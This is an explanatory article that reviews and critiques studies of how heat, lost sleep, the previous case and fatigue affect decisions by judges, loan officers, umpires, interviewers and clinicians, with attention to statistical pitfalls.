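Heat may still affect judges' rulings, despite the failure of one study. Behrer and Bolotnyy (2024), in *Heat and law enforcement*, tracked the court outcomes of more than 10 million arrests made in Texas from 2010 to 2017. On days with a mean temperature above 90°F (32°C), judges dismissed just under 5 percent fewer cases than on mild days. Prison sentences were about 6.5 percent longer and fines about 4 percent higher. Convictions, probation lengths and prosecutors' decisions did not clearly change.

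Texas courtrooms may be a better place to look for an effect, since some still relied on window air conditioners as late as 2021. Behrer and Bolotnyy could also separate the temperature on the day of the ruling from that on the day of the arrest, which was on average more than five months earlier. This matters because different crimes occur in hot weather. But they say their dates are when officials made or filed decisions, so a version of the asylum study's problem may remain. They also cannot publish the individual records, so other researchers have to request them from the state, which makes a line-by-line check like Spamann's harder.

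*Temperature and Convictions* (Craigie, Taraz and Zapryanova, 2023) found a similar pattern in 910,318 Indian criminal cases that ended in a conviction or an acquittal between 2010 and 2018. The average conviction rate was 18 percent, and it was 1.1 percentage points higher on days when the maximum temperature exceeded 37.7°C (about 100°F). The effect was larger in courts with poorer buildings. Indian judges decide without juries, and trials lasted more than two years on average, so the heat on the day of the verdict is a poor guide to the heat on the day of the crime. The researchers acknowledge that witnesses or prosecutors may have behaved differently in the heat and influenced the judge.

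*The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions* (Evans and Siminski, 2021) found no such pattern in 2.8 million cases from New South Wales, Australia, between 1994 and 2019. An extra 10°F raised the chance of a guilty outcome by 0.04 percentage points, and the confidence interval ruled out an increase above about 0.15 points. Temperature had no detectable effect on the type or severity of punishment either.

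Judges had little to decide in many of the Australian cases. The most common charge was driving over the alcohol limit, and courts found 99 percent of those defendants guilty. But Evans and Siminski also found no effect for assaults, where more than a fifth of cases ended without a guilty outcome. Spamann reports a similar result for about 470,000 sentences in US federal courts. An extra 10°F changed the chance of prison by 0.12 percentage points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.35, and had almost no effect on the length of prison sentences.

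Climate may account for some of the disagreement. The average temperature was 79°F in the Indian cases and 64°F in New South Wales, and more than 8 percent of the Indian rulings came on days that averaged above 90°F. Extreme heat in a poorly cooled courtroom could well affect judges even if warm weather outside an air-conditioned courtroom does not. The studies from Texas and India are the best evidence for an effect of extreme heat, but Roodman notes that nobody has examined them as closely as the asylum study.

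### The Monday after the clocks change

Heat can also disturb sleep, although Behrer and Bolotnyy found only weak signs that a hot night affected the next day's rulings. The start of daylight saving time allows a more direct test of lost sleep, because clocks in most of the United States go forward an hour during the night before Sunday, on a date unrelated to the defendants. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) compared federal sentences on the following Monday with those on other days, using data from 1992 to 2003. Sentences were about 5 percent longer on these "sleepy Mondays" than on the Mondays just before and after. They calculated a *p-value* of 0.005, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance 0.5 percent of the time if sleepy Mondays had no effect.

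The result seemed to pass further checks. *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that sentences on sleepy Mondays were also longer than those on all other Mondays combined and on all other days of the year combined. Sentences later in the same week did not differ from those a week earlier or later. But the Monday comparisons all use the same sleepy Mondays, so if those days happened to include some unusually long sentences, every one of these comparisons would be affected.

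In *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, Spamann (2018) first objected that the published figure came from a different model than the one the original article described. The described model, which he considers better, gives no statistically significant effect. The original researchers had reported in a note that the effect was not significant without their control variables. Adding controls is often sensible, but here the conclusion depended entirely on which ones they used and how.

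His second objection concerned the choice of outcome. A judge first decides whether to send someone to prison, and then for how long, so a study that measures only the length of prison sentences can make leniency look like harshness.

Suppose that on an ordinary Monday judges send 80 of 100 defendants to prison, for an average of 50 months. On a sleepy Monday they have identical defendants and give the same sentences, except that four people who would have received five months stay out of prison. The average for the remaining 76 is 52.4 months, almost 5 percent longer, although the only change was that four people received a lighter punishment. This is another example of selective dropout, here caused by the judges' own decisions.

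Spamann found that the effect became much smaller and lost statistical significance when he took the decision to imprison into account. In a 2017 draft of the same comment, he had also reported that the second measure of harshness pointed the opposite way. He objected there that the published result was significant only because of how the researchers had transformed the sentence variable and which cases they had left out. He considered neither choice well founded, and readers could not easily see them in the article.

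Researchers often transform sentence lengths by taking their logarithm. This turns equal percentage changes into equal steps, so going from 2 months to 4 counts as much as going from 10 years to 20. In plain months, the second change would count 60 times as much. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers who use this transformation must also decide how to treat people who receive no prison time. Each decision can be reasonable, and each can change whether a result is statistically significant.

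Spamann then looked at sentences from 2004 to 2016, which the original study had not used, and did not find the effect. His earlier draft had reported that sentences on sleepy Mondays in those years were shorter on average. Cho and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The original study now gives little reason to believe that losing an hour of sleep makes judges harsher, though serious sleep loss may still affect them.

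### Large samples and small p-values

The original asylum estimate was almost four standard errors from zero. If the method and data were sound and the researchers had planned a single test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 11,000 tries. The p-value depends on those conditions, and a large sample doesn't guarantee them.

Evans and Siminski show how leaving something out of a model can distort its estimates. They analyzed the same Australian cases with several sets of fixed effects. When they ignored the season, an extra 10°F appeared to raise the chance of a guilty outcome by 0.36 percentage points, more than ten standard errors from zero. When they compared each court only with itself in the same calendar month, the estimate fell to 0.04 points. Chance could not have produced the first result, but seasonal differences in crime could have. With millions of cases,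 even a slight mismatch between warm and cool days becomes statistically significant.

The Indian study's main model has separate controls for district and month, so it does not account for seasonal patterns that differ between districts. Its linear estimate converts to about 0.35 percentage points per 10°F, almost exactly the size of the spurious seasonal effect in New South Wales. This may be a coincidence, and Craigie and colleagues report that their result holds with other sets of fixed effects.

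A large number of cases can also make the data seem more informative than they are. The federal data for 1992 to 2003 include thousands of sentences but only 12 sleepy Mondays, each shared by all the defendants sentenced that day. One large group of defendants with long sentences could noticeably shift the average for those 12 days. A p-value will be too small if the calculation treats every sentence as a separate test of lost sleep.

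The asylum data had a milder version of this problem, since everyone in one city shared the same weather. But this does not explain the original result, which remained significant when Spamann allowed for related cases within each city. For the reply's estimate, Roodman found that a more cautious method raised the standard error only from 0.482 to 0.543. Even that increase would make the result narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance, because it had barely met it before.

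Choices made after seeing the data distort a p-value more. Roodman notes that the asylum model contained nine weather and pollution variables, and that the same researchers had emphasised pollution in earlier studies and used temperature as a control. Even if nine unrelated variables had no effect, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold. He does not claim to know that the researchers searched the variables for a significant result. Such a search could not explain the original asylum figure on its own, because the chance of at least one such result among nine variables is still less than one in 1,000 when the chance for each is one in 11,000.

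The coding errors account for part of that gap. Random mistakes usually make a real relationship harder to detect, but with enough of them, some will happen to strengthen a false one. Researchers have much more reason to recheck their code after a disappointing result than after one they expected, so mistakes that favour the hypothesis are more likely to survive until publication, even when everyone is honest.

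Journals can create the same problem even when no researcher has searched for a significant result. If 100 teams each test one influence that has no effect, about five will get a p-value below 0.05. If journals publish only those five, readers will conclude that judges are easily swayed. Evans and Siminski, who published their study in the journal Series of Unsurprising Results in Economics, warn that this selection makes null results like theirs less visible.

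Repeating an unchanged analysis on new years of data is a good way to check whether a result came from chance or from analysis choices that happened to suit the original data, since neither effect would be expected to recur. It does little to rule out a seasonal difference that the model doesn't account for, because that difference will recur every summer.

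## How the previous case shifts the next decision

The weather is the same for everyone in court on a given day, but the previous case changes with every decision. Researchers can therefore compare the same judge's decisions just after a yes and just after a no, often on the same day. If the order of cases is effectively random, the previous decision should not help predict the next one.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied consecutive decisions by US asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three groups they found *negative autocorrelation*, a tendency for a decision to be the opposite of the one before it. They think the most likely cause is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes the opposite outcome more likely next. The main alternative explanation is a *contrast effect*, judging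 a case by comparison with the previous one, so that it seems worse after a good case and better after a bad one.

The pattern is hard to measure because judges differ so much. In New York, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10 percent of their cases and three others in more than 80 percent. In pooled data, grants will tend to follow grants simply because some judges are lenient.

Comparing each judge only with their own average creates the opposite problem. Suppose a judge grants three of six cases by tossing a coin. Among the other five cases, two are grants if we set aside a grant, and three are if we set aside a denial, so the judge seems to alternate even though the tosses are independent. This distortion shrinks as the number of cases per judge grows. Chen and colleagues avoided it by controlling for the judge's last five decisions and grant rate in all other similar cases.

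### Judges, loan officers and umpires

The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges took them in the order they came in. Nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum, so the data can show that the previous ruling mattered but not which rulings were mistakes.

Across all cases, judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. The standard error was 0.3, so this is compatible with no effect. The gap grew to 1.1 points when the researchers left out judges who granted almost all or almost none of a given type of application, and to 1.6 points when both cases also fell on the same day. It reached 3.3 points, with a standard error of 0.8, when both applicants had also come to court the same way, either on their own initiative or after the authorities apprehended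 them.

These restrictions make sense, since a judge who refuses nearly everyone has few chances to alternate. But they leave only 16 percent of the decisions, and Chen and colleagues mention no preregistration, so the 3.3 points are better read as the top of a range than as the typical effect.

The order of the rulings is also less certain than the courts' first-in, first-out rule suggests. Spamann pointed out, in response to the temperature study, that judges in these courts can choose when to complete a case. If the timings used here partly reflect those choices, a judge who liked to finish a grant and a denial together would produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues did check the cases' recorded features and found no sign that strong and weak cases alternated.

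The loan officers' decisions came from a more controlled setting, an experiment on pay that Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper ran with officers recruited from Indian banks. Each officer judged real past applications, six to a session, in random order. The experimenters knew how the loans had turned out, so Chen and colleagues could identify mistakes when they reanalysed the data. The officers also had no reason to look even-handed, because their decisions didn't affect any applicant's loan and their banks never learned the order of those decisions.

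Under the flat-pay scheme, loan officers earned 20 rupees for every loan they approved, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. They were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. Two other schemes rewarded accuracy. The stricter one paid 50 rupees for approving a good loan and took away 100 for approving a bad one. Under both of these schemes, the difference was about a percentage point or less and could have been due to chance.

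The effect was much larger among moderate officers, who approved between 30 and 70 percent of files in their other sessions. On flat pay their gap was 23 points, enough to reverse 9 percent of their decisions. This estimate is one of the least certain in the study, because only 1,332 of the 9,168 decisions were on flat pay and moderate officers made about a quarter of those. Without the first file of each session, which has no predecessor, roughly 280 decisions remain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 35 points.

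The experiment had a flaw too. Most sessions contained four good loans and two bad ones, so three of the other five loans were good after a good loan, and four were good after a bad one. An officer who judged every loan perfectly would have been 20 points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. But the real officers approved 78 percent of the good loans and 62 percent of the bad ones, and at that level of skill the flaw accounts for only about half a point of the gap. Among officers on flat pay, a gap of 7 points remained after controlling for the true quality of the current loan. Some officers might have worked out the four-and-two pattern and used it, but those on accuracy pay had the most to gain from doing so and alternated least.

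Baseball has the clearest standard of the three. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call a strike if the pitch passed through a defined zone over home plate, and a ball otherwise. A tracking system measures each pitch's location to within a square centimetre. Chen and colleagues analysed about 900,000 calls from 2008 to 2012 that directly followed another call. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The gap was 3.5 points for pitches within 1.5 inches of the edge of the zone and 0.2 points for obvious pitches.

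Pitchers respond to the last call, but they were slightly more likely to throw a true strike after a called strike, which should make umpires more likely to repeat the call. The gap was 1.8 points after a correct call and 0.7 after a wrong one, whereas it should be largest after a mistake if umpires were making up for doubtful calls against one team. The baseball data can't rule out that umpires want to look balanced in front of a crowd, but the loan experiment can rule out that motive, at least for loan officers.

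### From a gap to reversed decisions

A gap of 3.3 points does not mean that the previous case settles 3.3 percent of decisions. Chen and colleagues convert one into the other with a formula:

share of decisions reversed = 2 × gap × a × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the overall approval rate, which they assume would be the same without the effect. Suppose judges grant 40 percent of applications. If the gap is 3.3 points and the average stays at 40 percent, the chance of a grant is 41.3 percent after a denial and 38.0 percent after a grant. The 60 percent of applicants who follow a denial gain 1.3 points each, and the 40 percent who follow a grant lose 2.0 points each. Each group accounts for reversals in about 0.8 percent of all cases, for a total of 1.6 percent.

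Chen and colleagues also report 1.6 percent, which they round to two in their introduction. The 29 percent grant rate in the full data would give 1.3 percent, but the grant rate was probably higher after they removed the judges who refused almost everyone. The exact rate matters little, because *a* × (1 − *a*) is never more than a quarter, so the share reversed can't exceed half the gap.

Reversing a decision sometimes corrects a mistake by accident, especially when someone makes many mistakes. Officers on flat pay were right about 66 percent of the time. If the moderate ones were equally accurate, a second formula in the study implies that reversing 9 percent of their decisions lowered their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points.

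### Interviews for grants and jobs

Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024) studied interviewers in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, which appeared in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025. They had a better measure of how good the previous case was. Their main dataset covers 29,466 interviews for a prestigious German study grant. At weekend workshops, each evaluator interviewed about twelve candidates over two days and rated them from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a yes. The other dataset covers 8,423 interviews at a consulting company, where evaluators typically saw three applicants in a day.

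Neither organisation set a quota for the day or the workshop. Both assigned candidates to evaluators and time slots effectively at random, once gender was taken into account. Radbruch and Schiprowski confirmed that one candidate's quality did not predict the next one's.

Every candidate received three independent assessments. The study measured the previous candidate's quality by averaging the other two evaluators' ratings, because an evaluator's mood could affect two of their own ratings in a row but not their colleagues' ratings. The researchers preregistered their main analyses of the grant data after testing their methods on an earlier year, which they then excluded. The preregistration did not cover the hiring data, but they followed the same plan for it as far as they could.

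Grant candidates were about 6 percentage points less likely to get a yes if the previous candidate had got one, a drop of about 15 percent from the average of 37 percent. For job applicants, the drop was about 13 points from an average of 31 percent, or about 40 percent. Most of the difference between the two settings comes from the number of interviews each evaluator did. In the grant workshops, the drop was about 10 points in an evaluator's second and third interviews but only 3 points in the tenth to twelfth. Evaluators at the company did only a few interviews each.

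The effect carried over to final decisions. Each candidate had two assessments that directly followed someone else's interview. One extra yes for either of those earlier candidates lowered the chance of a grant by 4.3 percentage points, from an average of 25 percent, and the chance of a job offer by 6.9 points, from an average of 29 percent.

The table compares the two studies, using the researchers' own figures for the share of decisions reversed where they report them and the formula where they don't.

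| Decisions | Drop in approvals after an approval (percentage points) | Share of decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum, all cases | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Asylum, same day and route, without extreme judges | 3.3 | 1.6% |
| Loans, flat pay, all officers | 8.1 | 2.6% |
| Loans, flat pay, moderate officers | 22.5 | 9% |
| Umpires, consecutive calls | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| Study-grant interviews | 5.7 | 2.7% |
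| Hiring interviews | 13.1 | 5.6% |

These reversals are noise because the order was unrelated to merit. They would become bias if an organisation always interviewed one group right after its strongest applicants. Graders and people who label AI responses also work through queues, but neither study included them.

### Expecting a change or comparing two cases

The gambler's fallacy changes what a judge expects before seeing the next case. Chen and colleagues adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which people imagine that cases are drawn from a small urn and not put back. If the urn holds five good cases and five bad ones, the chance of drawing a good one is 50 percent. After one good case it falls to 44 percent (four of nine), and after two to 37.5 percent (three of eight). The judge then combines this expectation with the evidence, so the expectation matters most when the evidence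 is unclear. The umpires' calls fit this prediction, although any small influence would matter most in a close call.

A contrast effect arises only once the judge has seen both cases. Radbruch and Schiprowski describe it roughly like this:

rating = quality + weight × (quality − benchmark)

The benchmark is an average of the earlier candidates the evaluator remembers, with recent and similar ones counting the most. Suppose a candidate's quality is 7 and the weight on the difference between that quality and the benchmark is 0.2. The rating is 6.8 if a strong previous candidate has left the benchmark at 8, and 7.2 if a weak one has left it at 6. In the full model, the weight also grows with the size of the difference.

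The contrast effect and the simple gambler's fallacy both predict a no after a yes, so the verdicts alone can't show which is at work. But their predictions differ if two candidates both got a yes and one was brilliant while the other was only just good enough. A contrast effect should hurt the next candidate more after the brilliant one, whereas the simple gambler's fallacy should hurt the next candidate equally after either.

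The studies disagree about whether the quality of the previous case affects the next decision. After accounting for the previous decision, Chen and colleagues found no reliable influence of quality among judges and loan officers, so they lean toward the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. Radbruch and Schiprowski did find an influence. For a given previous vote, a previous candidate who was one standard deviation better lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by 1.7 percentage points in the grant interviews and 3.7 percentage points in the hiring interviews.

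The interview test is the stronger of the two. It uses the ratings of two people who had met the candidate, while Chen and colleagues had to predict the strength of an asylum case from its recorded features. They accept that errors in these predictions could hide a contrast effect. But even the interview result does not rule out every form of the gambler's fallacy, because someone who is surer that the last case was good might expect a reversal more strongly.

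Both studies also looked at streaks, but drew opposite conclusions about the gambler's fallacy. Chen and colleagues found that, compared with after two denials, judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants, 3.7 points less likely after a denial followed by a grant, and 0.8 points less likely after a grant followed by a denial. They considered this consistent with the gambler's fallacy. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that two yes votes in a row had no more effect than the sum of their separate effects, and counted this as evidence against the gambler's fallacy.

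The asylum figures show little extra effect of a streak either. The separate effects of 3.7 and 0.8 points add up to 4.5, which is close to the streak effect of 5.5 given the uncertainty. For umpires, the two separate effects add up to 1.3 points, the same as the effect of two strikes in a row. The urn model also predicts no extra effect. After two draws from the urn of ten, the chance of a good case is 62.5 percent if both were bad, 50 percent if one was good and 37.5 percent if both were good, so each good case lowers it by 12.5 points. A contrast effect that reaches back two cases could produce the same pattern, so the streaks do little to show which explanation is right.

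The previous case seems to have more influence when it resembles the current one. In the grant interviews, the gap was about 8 points when the previous candidate was more similar to the current one than the candidate two places earlier was, and about 2 points when the previous candidate was less similar. The comparison used gender, field of study, migration background and whether the candidate's parents had gone to university. At the company, the previous applicant's cognitive ability lowered the current applicant's cognitive score nearly three times as much as the previous applicant's non-cognitive ability did. The pattern for non-cognitive scores was similar but weaker, and could have been due to chance.

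A contrast effect explains this easily, because people compare like with like. The gambler's fallacy would explain it only if evaluators had a separate expectation for each ability and each group of candidates, so Radbruch and Schiprowski favour a contrast effect.

Asylum judges also reacted more when the two applicants had the same nationality, with a gap of 6.2 points compared with 2.0 when the nationalities differed. But part of that difference may come from how the researchers identified families. They merged applicants into one case if they shared a nationality, lawyer, judge, hearing date and several other features, *including the decision*. Two unrelated applicants who matched on everything else were therefore counted as one case if the judge decided the same way for both, and as two if not. This selective dropout makes neighbouring cases look more different than they were. Chen and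 colleagues used stricter criteria than earlier researchers to limit the problem, and they point out that it can hardly explain the 2.0-point gap between applicants of different nationalities.

On balance, a contrast effect explains the interviews better. It may not explain the umpires' calls, because umpires apply a fixed strike zone and have less reason to compare one pitch with another. But umpires were slightly more likely to switch their call after an obvious strike than after a marginal one, as a contrast effect would predict.

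### Quotas and learning

A judge with a private limit of two grants in every five cases would also refuse more often after a grant. But such a judge should care only about how many grants have been used up, so a denial followed by a grant should have the same effect as a grant followed by a denial. The effects differed for asylum judges (3.7 points against 0.8, p = 0.05) and for umpires, who have no reason to ration strikes.

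The loan officers' results do not fit as well. Their approval rate fell by 6.9 percentage points after an approval followed by a rejection, but by only 3.2 points after a rejection followed by an approval, so the older approval seemed to matter more. The difference almost disappeared among moderate officers. The experimenters had also told the officers that about two-thirds of the loans in the pool were good, which gave them an obvious approval rate to aim for. Chen and colleagues reply that officers paid for accuracy should have been the most eager to hit a target, yet those officers alternated least.

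Evidence from the grant workshops suggests that learning does not explain why evaluators react to the previous candidate. An evaluator who does not yet know how good the candidates are has good reason to raise the bar after meeting a strong one, but it should not matter when that candidate appeared. In the workshops, the previous candidate had about three times the influence of the average other candidate. Evaluators should also learn less from a candidate whose quality is hard to judge, yet the previous candidate had just as much influence when the other two evaluators had disagreed about him or her.

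Radbruch and Schiprowski leave some room for quotas and learning. Candidates received lower ratings when the others in the sequence were better. Even candidates seen later had this effect, because evaluators could revise their ratings at the end. An informal target or a shifting standard could explain this general effect. It is also hard to rule out that evaluators learn from each candidate but quickly forget all but the latest.

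### Juries that repeated themselves

Sometimes a decision makes the same decision more likely in the next case. In *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making*, Hjalmarsson and Bindler studied more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries at London's Old Bailey in the 18th and 19th centuries. A guilty verdict made the next verdict 6.7 to 14.1 percent more likely to be guilty. They compared each jury with its own average, which tends to make decisions look as if they alternate, so the true tendency to repeat may have been stronger.

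Juries decide as a group, which may explain why they differ from a judge or an interviewer working alone. But similar cases that come up together can also produce repeated verdicts, as may have happened in the Israeli parole hearings.

The interview study supports the general finding of Chen and colleagues in a new setting, with a partly preregistered design. Nobody appears to have rechecked the data from either study as closely as Spamann rechecked those from the asylum and temperature study. Until someone does, the grant interviews are the strongest evidence that the previous case affects the next decision, and the 9 percent figure for loan officers is the weakest.

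### What reduced the effect

Paying for accuracy is the only remedy in the two studies that researchers randomly assigned and that seemed to work. The evidence is moderate. If pay had no effect, differences this large between the three schemes would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time for all officers and 4 percent for moderate officers. Officers who spent longer on a file also alternated less, but researchers didn't assign the time spent, and careful officers may differ in other ways.

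The effect was also smaller after longer breaks between interviews. In the grant workshops, it roughly halved when two interviews were at least an hour apart, and it was close to zero overnight. A fixed timetable set these intervals, so evaluators could not take a break when they felt they needed one. But time alone may not reduce the effect. Among candidates seen equally long ago, the effect was stronger if no other interview had taken place in between. Group discussions often filled the longer breaks, so an empty hour might reduce the effect less.

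The studies differ on whether experience reduces the effect. Asylum judges with more than eight years on the bench showed a gap of about 1.6 points, compared with 4.8 for the others, and individual judges alternated less as they gained experience. Interviewers showed no such improvement, whether they had attended more workshops or interview days or completed a two-day training course. The amount of practice may explain the difference, since judges decide cases for a living while the grant evaluators typically attend a workshop every year or two. Chen and colleagues add that experienced judges may believe in the gambler's fallacy as much as anyone, but rely on it less because they are better at assessing the case in front of them.

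Telling evaluators about the contrast effect did not noticeably help. From January 2023, the grant programme asked workshop organisers to explain it in their briefings. The organisers were to tell evaluators that a candidate had a 39 percent chance of a yes if the previous candidate had received a no, and 33 percent if the previous candidate had received a yes. They also advised evaluators to focus on the selection criteria and to go through the candidates in a different order when settling the final ratings.

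Radbruch and Schiprowski preregistered a comparison of workshops before and after the change, with 6,136 interviews. The gap did not shrink, and the estimates suggest that it grew slightly, though this could be chance. They conclude that the briefing did not halve the effect. Their estimates based on the previous candidate's quality support that conclusion, but those based on the previous vote are less precise, and three of the four do not rule out a halving. It is unclear how closely the organisers followed the script. A more demanding programme might work better than a few sentences at the start of a weekend.

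The remaining remedies exist only as simulations or proposals. Radbruch and Schiprowski wrote an algorithm that reorders candidates so that consecutive candidates have less in common. In their simulation it reduced the gap by about 40 percent, or 20 percent if it used only gender. These estimates assume that similarity itself causes the stronger effect and that evaluators would behave the same way with the new order. An organisation would also have to schedule people by characteristics such as gender and migration background, which candidates may not welcome.

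Holding more interviews would help because a candidate is unlikely to follow a strong rival every time. But the typical leftover error falls only with the square root of the number of affected interviews, so halving it takes four times as many. In the simulation, each candidate needed about ten assessments instead of three. A less time-consuming proposal is to flag borderline candidates who followed an unusually strong or weak candidate, and give only them another interview or a longer discussion. Neither organisation has reported trying this.

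## Clinicians late in the shift

By the end of a shift, a clinician has been making decisions for hours. *Decision fatigue* is the hypothesis that making many decisions worsens later ones or pushes them toward an easy default. It became a topic in medicine through studies that compared what doctors did at different times of day.

In 2014, Linder and colleagues reported that primary care physicians became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as a shift went on. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* gives the usual explanation, which is that tired doctors prescribe more often because a prescription satisfies the patient, shortens the visit and takes less mental effort.

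But a doctor who isn't tired might do the same. Someone running half an hour late has a good reason to keep visits short, and patients who have waited a long time may push harder for a prescription. Patients seen late in the shift may also differ from those seen earlier, for example if people who fell ill that morning get the last free appointments. The explanation matters because a break would help a tired doctor but put a late one further behind.

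Cancer screening seems to show the opposite trend. In a study in JAMA Network Open, clinicians ordered breast screening for about 64 percent of eligible patients at 8 a.m. but 48 percent at 5 p.m. According to the limbic's *Decision fatigue erodes doctors’ judgement as the day progresses*, the researchers thought rushed appointments might explain some of the decline. They also suggested decision fatigue, since a doctor who has already discussed screening several times that day may be less likely to raise it again. The patients could also be different. Someone who comes in at 5 p.m. may want a quick answer about a sore knee and prefer to discuss screening another day.

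Fatigue supposedly makes doctors do more in the first study and less in the second. Either could be the easier option, but if researchers decide which is easier after seeing the results, almost any trend over the day will look like decision fatigue. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, consider this flexibility the main problem with the research.

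In *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg (2021) predicted that doctors would order fewer tests per visit in the last hour of the day than in the first. The results, from 3,342 appointments with 20 doctors, were mixed. Sixteen of the doctors ordered fewer tests per visit in the last hour, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 80 tries. But only four doctors individually showed a statistically significant difference, and one of those ordered six or seven more tests per visit in the last hour. With each doctor weighted equally, the average drop was only about 0.2 tests per visit.

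### What the reviews counted

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. Forty-five percent of the quantitative tests for decision fatigue showed a significant effect. The effects appeared in diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment.

This is far more than the 5 percent expected by chance. But some of the effects may come from changes in the patients rather than the doctors, and journals may have favoured significant results. The other 55 percent don't show that fatigue is harmless, because a small study can miss a real effect.

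The review also concluded that researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately. A second review, *Clinical decision fatigue* (2025), found only one study that measured decision fatigue directly, while the others inferred it. The usual substitutes are the time of day, the hours worked or the number of patients seen, but the kind of patient can vary with each of these.

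Only about a quarter of the healthcare studies compare decisions with a predefined standard of quality, according to an estimate cited in *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* (Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues, 2026). The rest rely mainly on changes in what clinicians choose or on how tired they say they are. But a change in choices isn't always for the worse. Trinh and colleagues cite estimates that 10 to 50 percent of test orders are unnecessary and a finding that patients receive only about 55 percent of recommended care, so fewer tests in the afternoon could mean less waste or more missed illness.

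### Nurses on the telephone

Telephone advice lines offer a better test, because nurses take one call after another and don't choose their patients. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), Allan and colleagues examined about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline. They looked at how often nurses arranged for a caller to see another health professional the same day, which is the safest choice but uses the most resources. Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2023) reports that the odds of this choice rose by 5.5 percent with every call since the nurse's last break. Over ten calls, that would raise a 50 percent chance to about 63 percent. Neither the number of calls nor the hours since the start of the shift made a significant difference.

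Andersson and colleagues studied 1177, a similar service in Sweden. They first searched pilot data on 203,100 judgments by 200 nurses for situations where they could fairly compare tired nurses with rested ones. They then wrote a *registered report*, a form of preregistration in which a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers see the data. Until the journal accepted the plan, another organisation held the new records, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022.

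A nurse on this line typically takes about 21 calls in a shift of six to eight hours, and half of the calls last less than seven minutes. The nurse rates how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". Calls reach the nurses as they come in, in an effectively random order, so nobody can send the difficult ones to nurses who have just started work.

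This makes nurses comparable at any given moment, but callers at 8 a.m. may still differ from callers at midnight. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3 percent at around 6 p.m. and 21.1 percent at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think changes in the callers' problems or the closing of local clinics are more likely causes than decision fatigue, though they point out that someone could, in good faith, present the rise as evidence of fatigue.

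Their first comparison avoids this problem by using the hours when shifts overlap. On weekday afternoons between 1 and 5 p.m., some nurses were finishing a morning shift while others had just started. The morning group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for the afternoon group. Both groups took calls from the same pool of patients, and the same nurses generally worked both kinds of shift. The analysis also adjusted for each nurse's usual level and the half-hour in which the call came in.

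The second comparison was between calls before and after a break, defined as a pause of 8 to 40 minutes. Each side of the break had a run of at least five calls, with no more than five minutes between them. The calls came close together in time, so the mix of callers should have been similar before and after. But the records show only when nurses were on the phone, so half an hour of paperwork would look like a break.

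Andersson and colleagues reasoned that if tiredness makes it harder to gather and weigh information, a nurse will gather less of it and rely more on what is usually true of such callers. They therefore predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common rating for a given type of complaint, such as chest pain. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending someone to a doctor is safer than asking enough questions to rule out a serious illness.

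The data supported neither hypothesis. The table shows the four main tests. A positive *d* or an odds ratio above 1 would fit decision fatigue. A 95 percent credible interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in shift vs. early in shift | Nurse's usual rating | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
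| Late in shift vs. early in shift | Urgency | *d* = 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.10 | 22 |
| Before break vs. after break | Nurse's usual rating | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before break vs. after break | Urgency | *d* = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 |

These tests used far fewer calls than the headline number. The urgency comparisons included 9,648 calls in the overlapping shifts and 3,794 around breaks, and the comparisons of usual ratings included fewer.

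### What a Bayes factor of 22 means

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 22 for no effect means the observed ratings were 22 times more probable if fatigue has no effect than if it has the predicted effect. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of about 96 percent.

To calculate this, researchers first have to specify how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis predicts. Andersson and colleagues describe a very broad assumption, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Under this assumption, a change of several points in the urgency rating is quite plausible, although the scale spans only four points. Such a broad hypothesis gives little weight to small effects, so the calculation will favor "no effect" when the real difference is small, even if it isn't zero.

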